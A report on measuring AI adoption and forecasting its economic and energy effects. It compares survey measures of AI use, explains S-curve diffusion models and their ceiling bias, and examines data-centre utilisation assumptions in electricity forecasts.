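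The old wording also misled people who relied on it alone. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used Census data from November 2025 to estimate that 11 per cent of Americans, weighted by employment, were using AI at work, one percentage point lower than before. It described demand as flimsy. On the new question, the employment-weighted rate between November 2025 and January 2026 was 32 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. AI use in production may have stalled for a while, but the old question could not show whether use in offices had stalled too.

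The wording changed again after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Census Bureau put the new term in its questions, with a note giving the old one. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the survey of 19 October to 1 November, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. Nobody has established whether the new term caused the rise in "do not know" answers, or exactly when it entered the questionnaire. Until someone does, the 0.4-point fall is not evidence that uptake has peaked.

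### Surveys of workers and executives

Worker surveys give higher rates than the Census survey. Since August 2024, the Real-Time Population Survey has asked about 5,000 US adults online each quarter whether they use generative AI for their job. In May 2026, 45 per cent of workers said yes (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). Allen reports a figure of 41 per cent for November 2025, when the Census rate was about 18 per cent.

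Much of this gap arises because some measures count firms and others count workers. About 95 per cent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 per cent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees are under 1 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, and they use AI more. By October 2026, 41 per cent of these large firms were using AI, according to Willison's smoothed figures. A random worker is therefore much more likely to work at a firm that uses AI than a random firm is to use it.

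Executives report the highest rates. In a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, senior managers at firms employing 78 per cent of workers said their firms used AI. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the Census rate from 18 to 32 per cent, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Differences in the questions probably explain more of the rest. The Atlanta survey lists seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, whereas the Census asks a general question. The Atlanta figure falls to 54 per cent if only text generation with language models is counted. Allen instead thinks the biggest reason for the gap is probably the difference in samples and units, and also suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

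The worker and firm surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the Census data, firms where staff use AI for work tasks employ 41 per cent of workers. The same share of workers said they used AI in November 2025, so both figures can be right only if nearly everyone in those firms uses it. The Census survey leaves out farms and government, and some managers may not know what their staff use. People who answer online surveys may also be keener on AI than others. Bick and colleagues argue that this last bias is not large, because their ChatGPT figures match a survey that recruited people by postal address. They consider their figures a lower bound, since workers may not notice AI that is built into other software.

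Measured uptake is lower when only frequent use is counted. In November 2025, 35 per cent of workers had used generative AI in the previous week and 12 per cent had used it every day. Another survey, cited by Allen, puts daily use at 33 per cent of AI users. The 12 per cent of workers is equivalent to 29 per cent of AI users, so the two surveys roughly agree. Use is lower still as a share of working hours. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology news site @IT, reports related research in which executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

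Rates of use in a particular group can be much further from the national rate. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses. In August 2026, 86 per cent of them used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their main operations. Other surveys measure use by household. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) states that 57 per cent of Americans have used AI tools, but the figure comes from a Census survey that asked adults whether anyone in their household had.

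### Payment records and chat logs

Payment records do not depend on anyone's memory or on the wording of a question. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the share of businesses paying for an AI product or service at more than half in September 2026, about twice the Census rate. The data come from businesses that use Ramp's cards, and these may be younger and more technical than the average firm. The records miss free chatbots and AI bundled with other software, and they count subscriptions nobody uses.

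Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each sorted samples of conversations with their companies' AI systems into the O*NET tasks that exposure studies also use, and calculated the share of conversations that concern each task. Bick and colleagues show that these shares differ from diffusion shares because the number of conversations about a task depends on how much of that work there is, how many people use AI for it, and how many conversations each piece of work takes.

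Suppose AI is used for 20 per cent of email writing, which takes up 10 per cent of all work, and for 50 per cent of programming, which takes up 2 per cent. AI then assists with twice as much email work as programming work (2 per cent of all work against 1 per cent). But if programming takes five times as many conversations as the same amount of email work, it makes up 71 per cent of the conversations. Even if both took the same number, conversation logs would show only how AI use divides among tasks, so the forecaster would need another source for the total amount of work done with AI.

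Sorting conversations into tasks adds another error, because the software usually has no information about the user's occupation. It put more than 15 per cent of OpenAI's conversations under editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 per cent of workers. Many of those users were probably writing reports or legal documents, which O*NET treats as different tasks. No two of the three companies' figures have a correlation above 0.4. The OpenAI and Anthropic data that Bick and colleagues compared also leave out employer accounts, where much of the use at work takes place.

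### The nearest measure of the diffusion share

Bick and colleagues' own survey comes closer. It asks each worker's occupation, lists the ten most important O*NET tasks for it, and asks which the worker does and which generative AI regularly helps with. This gives, for each task, the share of workers doing it who regularly get help from generative AI. The share is 61 per cent for preparing research reports and zero for driving trucks. It is above half for fewer than 3 per cent of tasks and never exceeds 70 per cent.

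The published distribution implies an average rate of use of about 20 per cent across all tasks, less than half the share of workers who use AI at all. Forecasters need the rate for exposed tasks, which is higher. When Bick and colleagues predict use from exposure ratings, the highest prediction among the tasks they list is about 28 per cent.

These rates are still too high to use as diffusion shares, because a worker who regularly uses AI for reports may write most of them without it. The survey does not measure how often workers use AI for each task, but if those who use it for a task did so one time in four, for example, the average of 20 per cent would become a diffusion share of 5 per cent.

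Exposure ratings cannot replace measured uptake. They predict that 54 per cent of receptionists use AI, but only 8 per cent of those surveyed do. For computer and office machine repairers, they predict 36 per cent, but the surveyed figure is 76 per cent. People who do the same task also differ widely in whether they use AI for it. The task explains about 11 per cent of the variation, while the task and the individual together explain 44 per cent. A single rate for a firm or an occupation therefore hides most of the differences between workers.

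### Using the wrong ratio

Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030 has a diffusion share of 40 per cent and a TFP gain of about 3.2 per cent. The table replaces the diffusion share and keeps their other factors.

| Ratio used as the diffusion share | Value | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, weighted by employment (executives, November 2025) | 78% | 6.3% |
| Workers using generative AI for their job (May 2026) | 45% | 3.6% |
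| Korinek and colleagues' assumption for 2030 | 40% | 3.2% |
| Firms using AI (Census, end of July 2026) | 22% | 1.8% |
| Average rate across tasks (Bick and colleagues) | 20% | 1.6% |
| Illustrative share of task performances | 5% | 0.4% |

All of these ratios except the 2030 assumption and the 5 per cent come from surveys, and people call most of them adoption, but they differ by a factor of 16. The 22 per cent is an official measurement of the share of firms using AI in 2026. Using it for 2030 in place of an assumed 40 per cent is not necessarily cautious, because it assumes both that adoption stops growing and that every firm that uses AI uses it for all its exposed work.

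### BCG's forecast for the United Kingdom

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG)'s *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* calculates the TFP gain in each of 19 UK industries by multiplying the gain per worker using AI, the industry's exposure, and the change in the share of firms using AI between 2026 and 2036. In the model, that share rises from 8 to about 76 per cent, a change of 68 points, along a curve based on how UK businesses took up the internet. With BCG's default gain of 15 per cent per worker, an industry with an exposure of 0.30 has a TFP gain of 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.68, or about 3.1 per cent. BCG then divides this by a labour share of 0.57 to get the rise in output per worker, which is 5.4 per cent over the decade. Its results for the whole economy range from 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

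Firm adoption is a practical measure because the data exist. The Office for National Statistics regularly asks UK firms about AI, while no official survey counts the share of tasks done with it. In the same survey, about 35 per cent of firms reported using some form of AI, but BCG started from the 8 per cent that process data with machine learning, because it considers this closer to the deep use that raises productivity.

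That choice creates a problem similar to the break in the Census series. The curve starts from a narrow definition of AI use but rises towards a ceiling of 91 per cent, the share of businesses that use the internet at all. Some of the 68-point rise may therefore result from the change of definition. If BCG's curve started at 35 per cent, it would reach 88 per cent by 2036, a rise of 53 points, and every result would be about a fifth lower. The narrow definition also fits poorly with the gains per worker, several of which come from trials of chatbots and coding assistants.

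The larger objection is that adopting firms use AI in only part of their work. BCG multiplies a gain per AI-using worker by the share of firms that adopt AI, which overstates use by treating every exposed worker in those firms as a user. In the US, 57 per cent of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed by the Census Bureau. Counting firms equally, on the other hand, understates use, because large firms adopt sooner and employ more people. Weighting firms by employment would still not show how much of the work inside each firm involves AI.

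BCG describes its results as an estimate of potential, not a GDP forecast. Adopting firms may use AI much more widely by 2036 than they do now, but that is a further assumption, and BCG's formula has no factor for how widely they use it. If they used AI for half of their exposed work in 2036, BCG's range would fall to between 0.15 and 0.4 points a year.

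## Uptake curves and the unknown ceiling

A survey measures how many firms use AI now, but the product formula needs a value for 2030 or 2035. Many forecasters project that value with an S-curve, as BCG did for UK firms. Three numbers describe most S-curves: the speed of growth, the date when growth is fastest, and the ceiling. Early data usually give a reasonable estimate of the speed but almost no information about the ceiling, which can matter more than anything else after the first few years.

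### The curves and the behaviour they assume

The logistic curve assumes that people take up a technology because others already use it, and that growth slows as the remaining non-users run out. If Q is the share of firms using AI, L is the ceiling and k is the speed, uptake grows at the rate

dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/L)

While Q is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and uptake grows by almost the same percentage every year. Growth in percentage points is fastest when Q reaches half of L. As a function of time, the curve is

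Q = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where t0 is the year in which uptake reaches half the ceiling. The second half of the curve mirrors the first.

In the substitution model that Fisher and Pry published in 1971, a new technology takes over from an old one. If F is the new technology's share of the market, the old one has 1 − F, and

ln(F / (1 − F)) = k(t − t0)

The left side, the log odds, rises in a straight line over time, so the ratio of new to old grows by the same factor every year. If a new product goes from 10 to 20 per cent of sales in a year, the ratio goes from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The model gives 36 per cent the next year and 56 per cent the year after. This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent. For a lower ceiling, the forecaster replaces 1 − F with the gap between current uptake and the ceiling.

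A logistic curve cannot start from zero, because there would be nobody to copy. Frank Bass's 1969 model solves this by adding people who adopt independently:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly other people's adoption influences them. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of models based on Bass's, call people who decide for themselves innovators and those who follow others imitators. With a p of 0.02 and a q of 0.4 a year, about 2 per cent of non-users adopt per year at launch. Once 30 per cent have adopted, the rate is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 14 per cent. New adoptions peak after ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) years, which is about seven. To get the number of users, the forecaster multiplies F by the ceiling, the total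 number of eventual adopters, which still has to be assumed.

Langrené and colleagues describe an extension that lets adopters stop using a product, which matters for AI because a firm can cancel a subscription. If a tenth of users stopped each year in the example above, uptake would level off at about 77 per cent of the market instead of 100, even though every firm could use the product. Other extensions add prices or give each generation of a product its own market.

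The Gompertz and Bertalanffy-Richards curves drop the assumption that the two halves mirror each other. The Gompertz curve is

Q = L × e^(−e^(−k(t − t0)))

Its percentage growth rate falls by a constant proportion every year from the start. Growth in percentage points is fastest at 37 per cent of the ceiling, and a long, slow tail follows. The Richards curve adds a shape parameter, β, to the logistic:

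dQ/dt = kQ(1 − (Q/L)^β)

A β of 1 gives the logistic curve, and with a lower β growth is fastest before uptake reaches half its ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford, reports that a β of about two-thirds fits past technologies best. At that value, growth is fastest at about 46 per cent of the ceiling.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

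Suppose 2 per cent of firms use a technology in year 0 and 3 per cent in year 1. Logistic curves with ceilings of 30 per cent and 90 per cent can both pass exactly through these points. The table extends both curves, along with Gompertz and Richards curves through the same points.

| Curve | Ceiling | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 30% | 4.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Logistic | 90% | 4.5% | 14% | 54% |
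| Richards (β = 2/3) | 30% | 4.4% | 11% | 23% |
| Richards (β = 2/3) | 90% | 4.4% | 13% | 45% |
| Gompertz | 30% | 4.2% | 9% | 18% |
| Gompertz | 90% | 4.3% | 10% | 26% |

In year 2 the six curves are within 0.3 percentage points of one another, but in year 10 the highest is three times the lowest. The shape matters as well as the ceiling, since a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 90 per cent gives the same figure in year 10 as a logistic curve with a ceiling of 30 per cent. Using the two logistic values as the diffusion share in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario would give a TFP gain of about 2 per cent with the lower ceiling and more than 4 per cent with the higher one.

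A third reading fixes the ceiling of a logistic curve only if it is almost perfectly accurate. If uptake is 2 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in the second, a reading of 4.40 per cent in the third implies a ceiling of 24 per cent. A reading of 4.45 implies 46.5 per cent, and 4.50 implies no ceiling at all, because uptake would then have grown by exactly half each year. The Census Bureau publishes its rate of AI use to one decimal place, so a reading of 4.45 would appear as 4.4 or 4.5.

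The Bureau's own figures show the same problem. A logistic curve through the first and latest readings on the new question, 17.3 and 24.6 per cent, reaches 39 per cent by autumn 2030 if the ceiling is 40 per cent, and 68 per cent if it is BCG's 91 per cent. The survey's reading for late April 2026, 19.8 per cent, does not help to choose between the ceilings, because the two curves give nearly the same value for that date, 21.1 and 20.9 per cent, and both miss the reading by more than a point.

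### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

A forecaster can estimate the ceiling by finding the value that best fits the data, instead of assuming one. Wagenvoort tested how well this works on simulated data. He generated yearly readings from a logistic curve with a known ceiling and a speed of 0.3 a year, and added random errors of about 10 per cent of each early reading. He then kept 50 years of readings, ending at a chosen stage of diffusion, and fitted a new curve to them by searching for the ceiling that brought them closest to a straight Fisher-Pry line. He repeated this 10,000 times for each stage.

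When the data stopped at 5 per cent of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was about 40 per cent of the true one. The middle half of the estimates ran from 20 to 55 per cent, so more than three-quarters were too low. The fitted curves also predicted the fastest growth in seven years, when it was really ten years away. A typical forecast therefore stayed close to the true curve until about 20 per cent of the true ceiling and then flattened. The bias disappeared only when the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the curve.

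The estimates of speed were nearly unbiased throughout, because every reading reflects the steepness of the early rise. The ceiling hardly affects the readings until growth slows, so many combinations of a ceiling and a date of fastest growth fit about equally well. This explains why the ceiling estimates scatter but not, by itself, why most of them are too low. Wagenvoort attributes the low estimates to the geometry of seeing only the beginning of a curve.

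The size of the bias depends on the errors in the data and on the method. Another common method fits the curve directly to the uptake figures instead of to their log odds. Its median estimate of the ceiling was 70 per cent of the true value, and the middle half of its estimates ran from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. A few enormous values made the average forecast far too high. When errors were proportional to the size of the reading, the bias was negligible at an error level of 0.1 on Wagenvoort's scale but not at 0.25. He calls the bias a fundamental property of fitting curves to incomplete data, but his results show only that it appears in most of the realistic cases he tried.

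Wagenvoort offers the bias as a statistical explanation of Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Curves fitted to early data slightly overestimate the next few years and greatly underestimate later ones. He lists AI adoption among the areas where forecasters should expect this pattern. Surveys of AI use have far fewer readings than the 50 in his main simulations, so a ceiling fitted to them would be even less reliable.

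### Correcting the bias

Wagenvoort's correction uses a parametric bootstrap, which measures a method's error by running it on simulated data whose true values are known. The forecaster fits a curve to the real data and keeps the estimates of speed and random error, which are fairly reliable. The forecaster then uses these estimates to simulate many series with a known ceiling, cuts the series off at different stages and fits a curve to each. The average ratio of fitted to true ceiling measures the bias at each stage.

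The forecaster next works out which stage the real technology has reached, by finding the artificial series whose fitted curves place the fastest growth as far ahead as the curve fitted to the real data does. The forecaster then divides the real technology's fitted ceiling by the ratio for that stage. If the fitted ceiling is 24 per cent and the ratio is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 60 per cent. The forecaster then fits the speed and date again with the new ceiling. If the ceiling is a share of firms or workers, the forecaster also needs to check that it does not exceed 100 per cent, because a fitted ceiling of 50 per cent with the same ratio would become 125 per cent.

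In the simulations at 5 per cent diffusion, this brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling but widened the range of the middle half of the estimates to 60 to 125 per cent of the true value. The method needs random errors that grow with the size of the market. It also worked less well when Wagenvoort doubled the errors to 0.2, because the estimates of speed and error became less reliable.

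He applied it to electric vehicles and solar power, and compared the results with the net-zero scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Measure | 2024 | Corrected forecast for 2030 | IEA net-zero scenario for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of new car sales | About 20% | About 70% | 65% |
| Electric share of all cars | About 5% | Over 25% | 22% |
| Solar capacity | 1,852 GW | 9,035 GW | 6,699 GW |

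Wagenvoort is right to present these figures as a demonstration of the method. The car data cover only 15 years, and the estimated random errors are between 0.36 and 0.52, several times the 0.1 at which the method worked well.

Solar capacity grew more slowly in 2025 than the corrected forecast implies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026) cites a world capacity of roughly 2,400 GW at the end of 2025, after record additions of 511 GW that year. Capacity therefore grew by about 27 per cent, but the corrected forecast requires an average of 30 per cent a year from 2024 to 2030. Percentage growth on a logistic curve falls every year, so growth in 2025 should have been above that average. To reach the forecast 9,035 GW by 2030, additions would now have to average about 1,330 GW a year, 2.6 times the record. One year is weak evidence,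 but it suggests that the correction went too far.

The forecast for car sales is easier to defend. The electric share of Norway's car sales rose from 22 to 80 per cent between 2015 and 2021, and the forecast requires the log odds of the global share to rise about five-sixths as fast. Norway gave electric cars strong policy support, which other countries may not match.

### A curve against a model of household decisions

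Some forecasters model the decision to adopt instead of fitting a curve to total uptake. Souyris and colleagues did this for rooftop solar in Austin, Texas, using records for individual households. In their model, each household compares installing panels this quarter with waiting. The comparison depends on the household's likely savings after rebates and on how many neighbours within a mile already have panels. The team estimated the model on 33 quarters of data, up to early 2012, and predicted installations in the next five quarters. They then did the same with a Bass curve fitted to total installations.

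The Bass forecasts were wrong by 47 per cent on average, and the household model's by 16 per cent. The team attributes the Bass model's error to solar power in Austin being at an early stage, before it had formed the S-shape that the Bass equation fits. Their fitted values support this, as they put the peak of new installations about 24 years after the start of the data. By the end of the eight years of data, the fitted curve had reached only about 4 per cent of its ceiling.

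The gap between the two models is probably smaller than these errors suggest. Souyris and colleagues compared many versions of their own model on the same five quarters and chose one that did well, while the Bass curve had no such advantage. The Bass curve also left out prices, although versions that include them have existed since 1994. Versions of the household model that left out neighbours had errors of 30 to 38 per cent. When the influence of neighbours grew with the logarithm of their number instead of in proportion to it, the error was 55 per cent, worse than the Bass curve. A model of household decisions can therefore forecast better than a fitted curve, but only if it describes those decisions correctly. Five quarters is also too short a period to test any model's ceiling.

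The household model shows how a rise in uptake can distort a forecast. In the team's simulations, households hurried to install panels before a rebate expired, and installations dropped afterwards. A forecaster who fitted a curve just before the deadline would have mistaken the rush for faster growth. Cheap introductory offers for AI tools could have the same effect.

### Borrowing the speed or the ceiling from another technology

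When a technology's own data cover too short a period, forecasters often take the speed or ceiling of its uptake from an older technology. BCG took both from the internet, and the OECD bases its adoption scenarios on earlier technologies. Arnon compared generative AI with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after the first mass-market product for each of these, between 40 and 50 per cent of workers were using the technology at work. Growth then slowed sharply but continued.

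The adoption rate that he bases on this history is the share of profitable tasks for which firms have taken up AI. It is separate from the 23 per cent of exposed tasks that he treats as profitable to automate. If a forecaster instead multiplied the 23 per cent by a worker adoption curve that levelled off at 50 per cent, AI would reach only 11.5 per cent of exposed tasks. That would count unprofitable tasks twice, because some of the workers who never adopt would be those whose tasks were not profitable to automate.

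In Arnon's projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The total gain grows from 1.5 per cent by 2035 to 3.7 per cent by 2075, so about 60 per cent of the 2075 gain comes after 2035. The gain comes late partly because he assumes that the saving per task rises over time, and partly because he assumes that AI spreads slowly, as older technologies did.

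Measured by the share of workers who use it at all for their job, generative AI has spread faster than these precedents. In May 2026, three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, 45 per cent of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used it for their job, a level the older technologies took about ten years to reach. But a worker with a computer on the desk in 1990 probably used it most days, whereas only 12 per cent of workers used generative AI daily in November 2025. A forecaster who compared daily use would find a much smaller lead.

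The older technologies are also measured differently from one another. Arnon's figures for computers and the internet are shares of workers, but his figure for cloud computing is the share of employment in firms that use it. For smartphones, he counted industries in which at least 2 per cent of job advertisements mentioned them. By the cloud method, the figure for AI would be the share of workers whose firms have it, which was 78 per cent in the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives.

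The choice of technology used to set the speed of uptake can determine the forecast. The next table starts from the latest Census reading, in which 24.6 per cent of US firms use AI, and extends it to autumn 2030 on logistic curves. The speeds come from the Bass curve for solar panels in Austin, the two ends of BCG's internet-based curve, Norway's car sales, and the Census readings since November 2025. Each speed is the yearly rise in log odds.

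| Source of the speed | Yearly speed | Firms using AI in 2030, ceiling of 40% | Firms using AI in 2030, ceiling of 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop solar in Austin | 0.19 | 31% | 40% |
| Internet use by UK firms | 0.40 | 35% | 59% |
| Electric car sales in Norway | 0.44 | 36% | 62% |
| AI's own recent growth | 0.84 or 0.52, depending on the ceiling | 39% | 68% |

With the higher ceiling, changing the comparison technology moves the 2030 figure by up to 28 points. The ceiling matters more for fast technologies, because a slow one is still far below either ceiling in 2030. Solar panels are a poor match for AI, since a household pays thousands of dollars upfront for them, while a firm can try a chatbot for a small monthly fee. The internet is a closer match, but firms had to buy equipment and get connected before they could use it, whereas they can use AI with the computers and connections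 they already have.

Comparisons with past technologies also leave out failures. Computers, smartphones and the internet are chosen because they spread. Langrené and colleagues describe the keyboard that August Dvorak invented in 1932, which was more comfortable and efficient than the standard one but never caught on. Forecasters who use only successful examples assume that AI will succeed, which is a safer assumption for chatbots than for a particular use of AI, such as automated contract review.

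### When an S-curve is still useful

*Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) argues that mistakes usually come more from how people read a diffusion curve than from the curve itself. It groups the common mistakes under six headings: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. It warns against treating total stock, yearly additions and market share as interchangeable, and against confident curve fitting while a technology is still in its formative phase.

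For AI, an error of level could mean using a curve for large firms to forecast all firms, and an error of stage could mean fitting a ceiling to the first few survey readings. Treating the share of firms using AI as the share of work done with it is an error of object. Reading BCG's estimate of potential as a prediction is an error of purpose. Taking a good fit as proof that firms copy one another is an error of interpretation, and extending a curve from two years of data to 2050 is an error of horizon.

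Tankwa also points out that levels, logs and growth rates give different impressions of speed. On the 90 per cent logistic curve from the earlier example, uptake rises from 3 to 4.5 per cent between years 1 and 2, and from 35 to 44 per cent between years 8 and 9. The later rise is about six times larger in percentage points, but the growth rate falls from 49 to 26 per cent. The log odds rise by the same amount in both years.

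Tankwa treats S-curves as patterns that often appear in data, not as laws or causes. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (Mercure, Lam and colleagues, 2017) shows that uptake can follow an S-curve because buyers copy one another, or because a growing industry makes the product available to more people. The paper notes that these causes are hard to tell apart in the data. For AI, falling costs are a third possible cause, since each drop in price makes the technology worthwhile for more firms. Each cause leads to a different forecast if conditions change. A shortage of chips would slow uptake that depends on supply, but might matter less if firms were waiting to see competitors succeed.

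The curves are still useful because they summarise a messy history in a few numbers that others can check, and give a benchmark for judging whether a technology is spreading unusually fast. They are also safer over long periods than a straight line or constant percentage growth, because the ceiling keeps uptake within possible limits. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) reports that Richards curves, fitted with the help of data on 120 older technologies, usually forecast to within a factor of two even from 5 per cent diffusion. That margin is still wide for AI uptake, since a forecast of 30 per cent would allow for actual uptake of 60 per cent.

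Forecasters can also work out which phase of growth a technology is in without fitting a full curve. In tests on past data, *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) found that measures of growth phase forecast better than fitted S-curves or year-on-year trends. The fastest growth in leading countries also gave a reliable upper limit for growth worldwide. The fastest growth in any industry could give a similar limit for AI, if the survey question and the unit stayed the same.

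## How much of the installed capacity is used

An installed chip may stand idle for much of the day. To estimate electricity use, revenue or research output from installed capacity, forecasters multiply it by utilisation, the fraction of installed or purchased capacity in use over a period. Companies publish little measured data on utilisation. One US national laboratory halved the utilisation it assumed for a major use of AI chips within eighteen months.

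### Four ratios with the same name

Suppose a chip has a rated power of 1,000 watts and a top speed of 1,000 trillion calculations a second. Over a year it has work to do 90 per cent of the time, draws 700 watts on average, and averages 350 trillion calculations a second. Its utilisation is 90 per cent by hours, 70 per cent by power and 35 per cent by calculation rate. Real chips show such gaps because a chip counts as busy while it waits for data from memory or other chips, and it uses less power when waiting than calculating.

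The 70 per cent figure is the right one for forecasting electricity use. Using 90 per cent instead would make the forecast 29 per cent too high, and using 35 per cent would halve it. The 35 per cent figure suits an estimate of how much training a developer can do, and a cloud company deciding whether to order more chips may care most about the 90 per cent figure.

Utilisation can also be measured for software licences. If a firm buys 1,000 AI licences and 300 employees use theirs in a given month, utilisation is 30 per cent. Any productivity gain comes from those 300 employees, but the seller's revenue depends on all 1,000 licences, and payment records count them all (see the section on uptake).

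Published utilisation figures do not always make clear which ratio they measure. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, define utilisation as a server's average computational intensity over a year, as a share of its maximum. They put it at 80 per cent for servers that train AI models. The 2024 edition gave the same figure but called it "operational time". The 2026 report also cites a news headline in which Google claims "100% utilization" for eight-year-old chips. This probably means every chip has a job assigned, since a large group of chips is unlikely to calculate at top speed all year.

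### A bottom-up electricity forecast

A bottom-up forecast starts from the equipment and adds up what it uses:

electricity = chips × power per chip × utilisation × cooling overhead × hours

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. It covers cooling overhead and losses in the building's power supply.

A million chips that each need 1 kilowatt, including their share of the server's power, need 1 gigawatt (GW) in total. Running at full power for the 8,760 hours of a year, they would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), and a PUE of 1.2 raises this to 10.5 TWh. At 80 per cent utilisation the total is 8.4 TWh, and at 50 per cent it is 5.3 TWh.

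Smith and colleagues buy market data on how many servers and chips manufacturers ship. Each year they add new shipments to the installed stock and remove AI servers after an assumed five-year life. They take rated power mostly from manufacturers' specifications and PUE from simulations, which give 1.14 for AI data centres in 2030 and 1.36 for all US data centres.

The number of chips and the power per chip have to refer to the same kind of chip. Recent market forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, yet revenue forecasts have risen, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, more powerful units. Multiplying an old chip count by the power of the new chips could therefore greatly overstate electricity use. The market research firm IDC counts future high-end chips as equivalents of one current Nvidia model, the B300.

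The simple formula also treats an idle chip as using no electricity. Berkeley Lab's model therefore averages the power of working and idle servers, weighted by the time spent in each state. The next table applies this method to the 1 GW example. The table uses full rated power for working servers, which is somewhat too high for most of them.

| Share of time working | Idle servers draw nothing | Idle servers draw 20% of rated power | Idle servers draw 30% |
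|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.4 TWh | 8.8 TWh | 9.0 TWh |
| 50% | 5.3 TWh | 6.3 TWh | 6.8 TWh |
| 20% | 2.1 TWh | 3.8 TWh | 4.6 TWh |

Idle power hardly affects the estimated electricity use of a busy server, but roughly doubles it at 20 per cent utilisation. Lower utilisation reduces forecast electricity use if the forecaster starts from the number of chips shipped. It increases forecast use if the forecaster starts from the amount of AI work people want done, because companies then need more chips and use more idle power for each piece of work. If idle power is 20 per cent of full power, the same work takes 1.7 times as much electricity on servers that are busy 20 per cent of the time as on servers that are busy 80 per cent of the time.

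### Assumed values and what measurements show

Berkeley Lab has changed its utilisation assumptions several times. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, reported that the team assumed average utilisation of 70 per cent while preparing the 2024 edition. The published edition split AI work into training and inference (running a finished model to answer users). Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028* gives the ranges in that edition.

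| Berkeley Lab edition | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Working assumption before the 2024 edition | 70% (no split) | 70% (no split) |
| 2024 | 80% (range 75–85%) | 40% (range 37.5–42.5%) |
| 2026, values for 2030 | 80% (range 75–85%) | 20% (range 20–30%) |

The 2024 values came from conversations with industry experts, not measurements. Experts later told Smith and colleagues that 40 per cent was too high for inference, because companies install enough servers for peak demand and many are underused at other times. The team therefore gave inference servers the same utilisation as ordinary company servers, which they assume will reach 20 per cent by 2030. Several experts agreed, but the team still found no verifiable data on typical levels. The new value is far outside the 2024 range, so that range was too narrow given how little was known.

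The evidence on idle power is better. In measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, idle AI servers drew 20 per cent of their rated power, and a hardware architect at a large chip maker confirmed the figure. Other experts thought it could reach 50 per cent in commercial data centres, where operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster. The laboratory measurements do not show how companies configure their servers, so they cannot settle which figure applies there.

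Smith and colleagues then changed one group of assumptions at a time to see how their forecast for 2030 moved.

| Assumption changed | US data-centre electricity in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference case) | 649 TWh | — |
| 15% fewer AI chips shipped | 578 TWh | −11% |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 TWh | +2% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9% |
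| Idle power and inference utilisation both 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +21% |

The last row has the largest effect and the weakest data. It combines two changes, each of which accounts for roughly half of the rise under the team's formula. Training makes up about a fifth of AI servers' power in 2030, so average utilisation across all AI servers is 32 per cent in the reference case. Keeping the 2024 edition's 40 per cent for inference would have raised that average to 48 per cent and the forecast by roughly 120 TWh, which is more than the effect of a 15 per cent cut in chip shipments.

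A forecaster who starts from the size of a grid connection also needs to know how much of it is used. Data centres request more power than they expect to draw, to allow for backup equipment and maintenance, and Smith and colleagues estimate that they use around 50 per cent of what they request on average. Their forecast of 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW, which would require 148 GW of connections. Anyone who assumed the 148 GW was fully used all year would get about 1,300 TWh, twice the forecast. Smith (2025), in the conference presentation *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, warned about this conversion because the industry usually talks about gigawatts of capacity, while Berkeley Lab reports electricity consumed.

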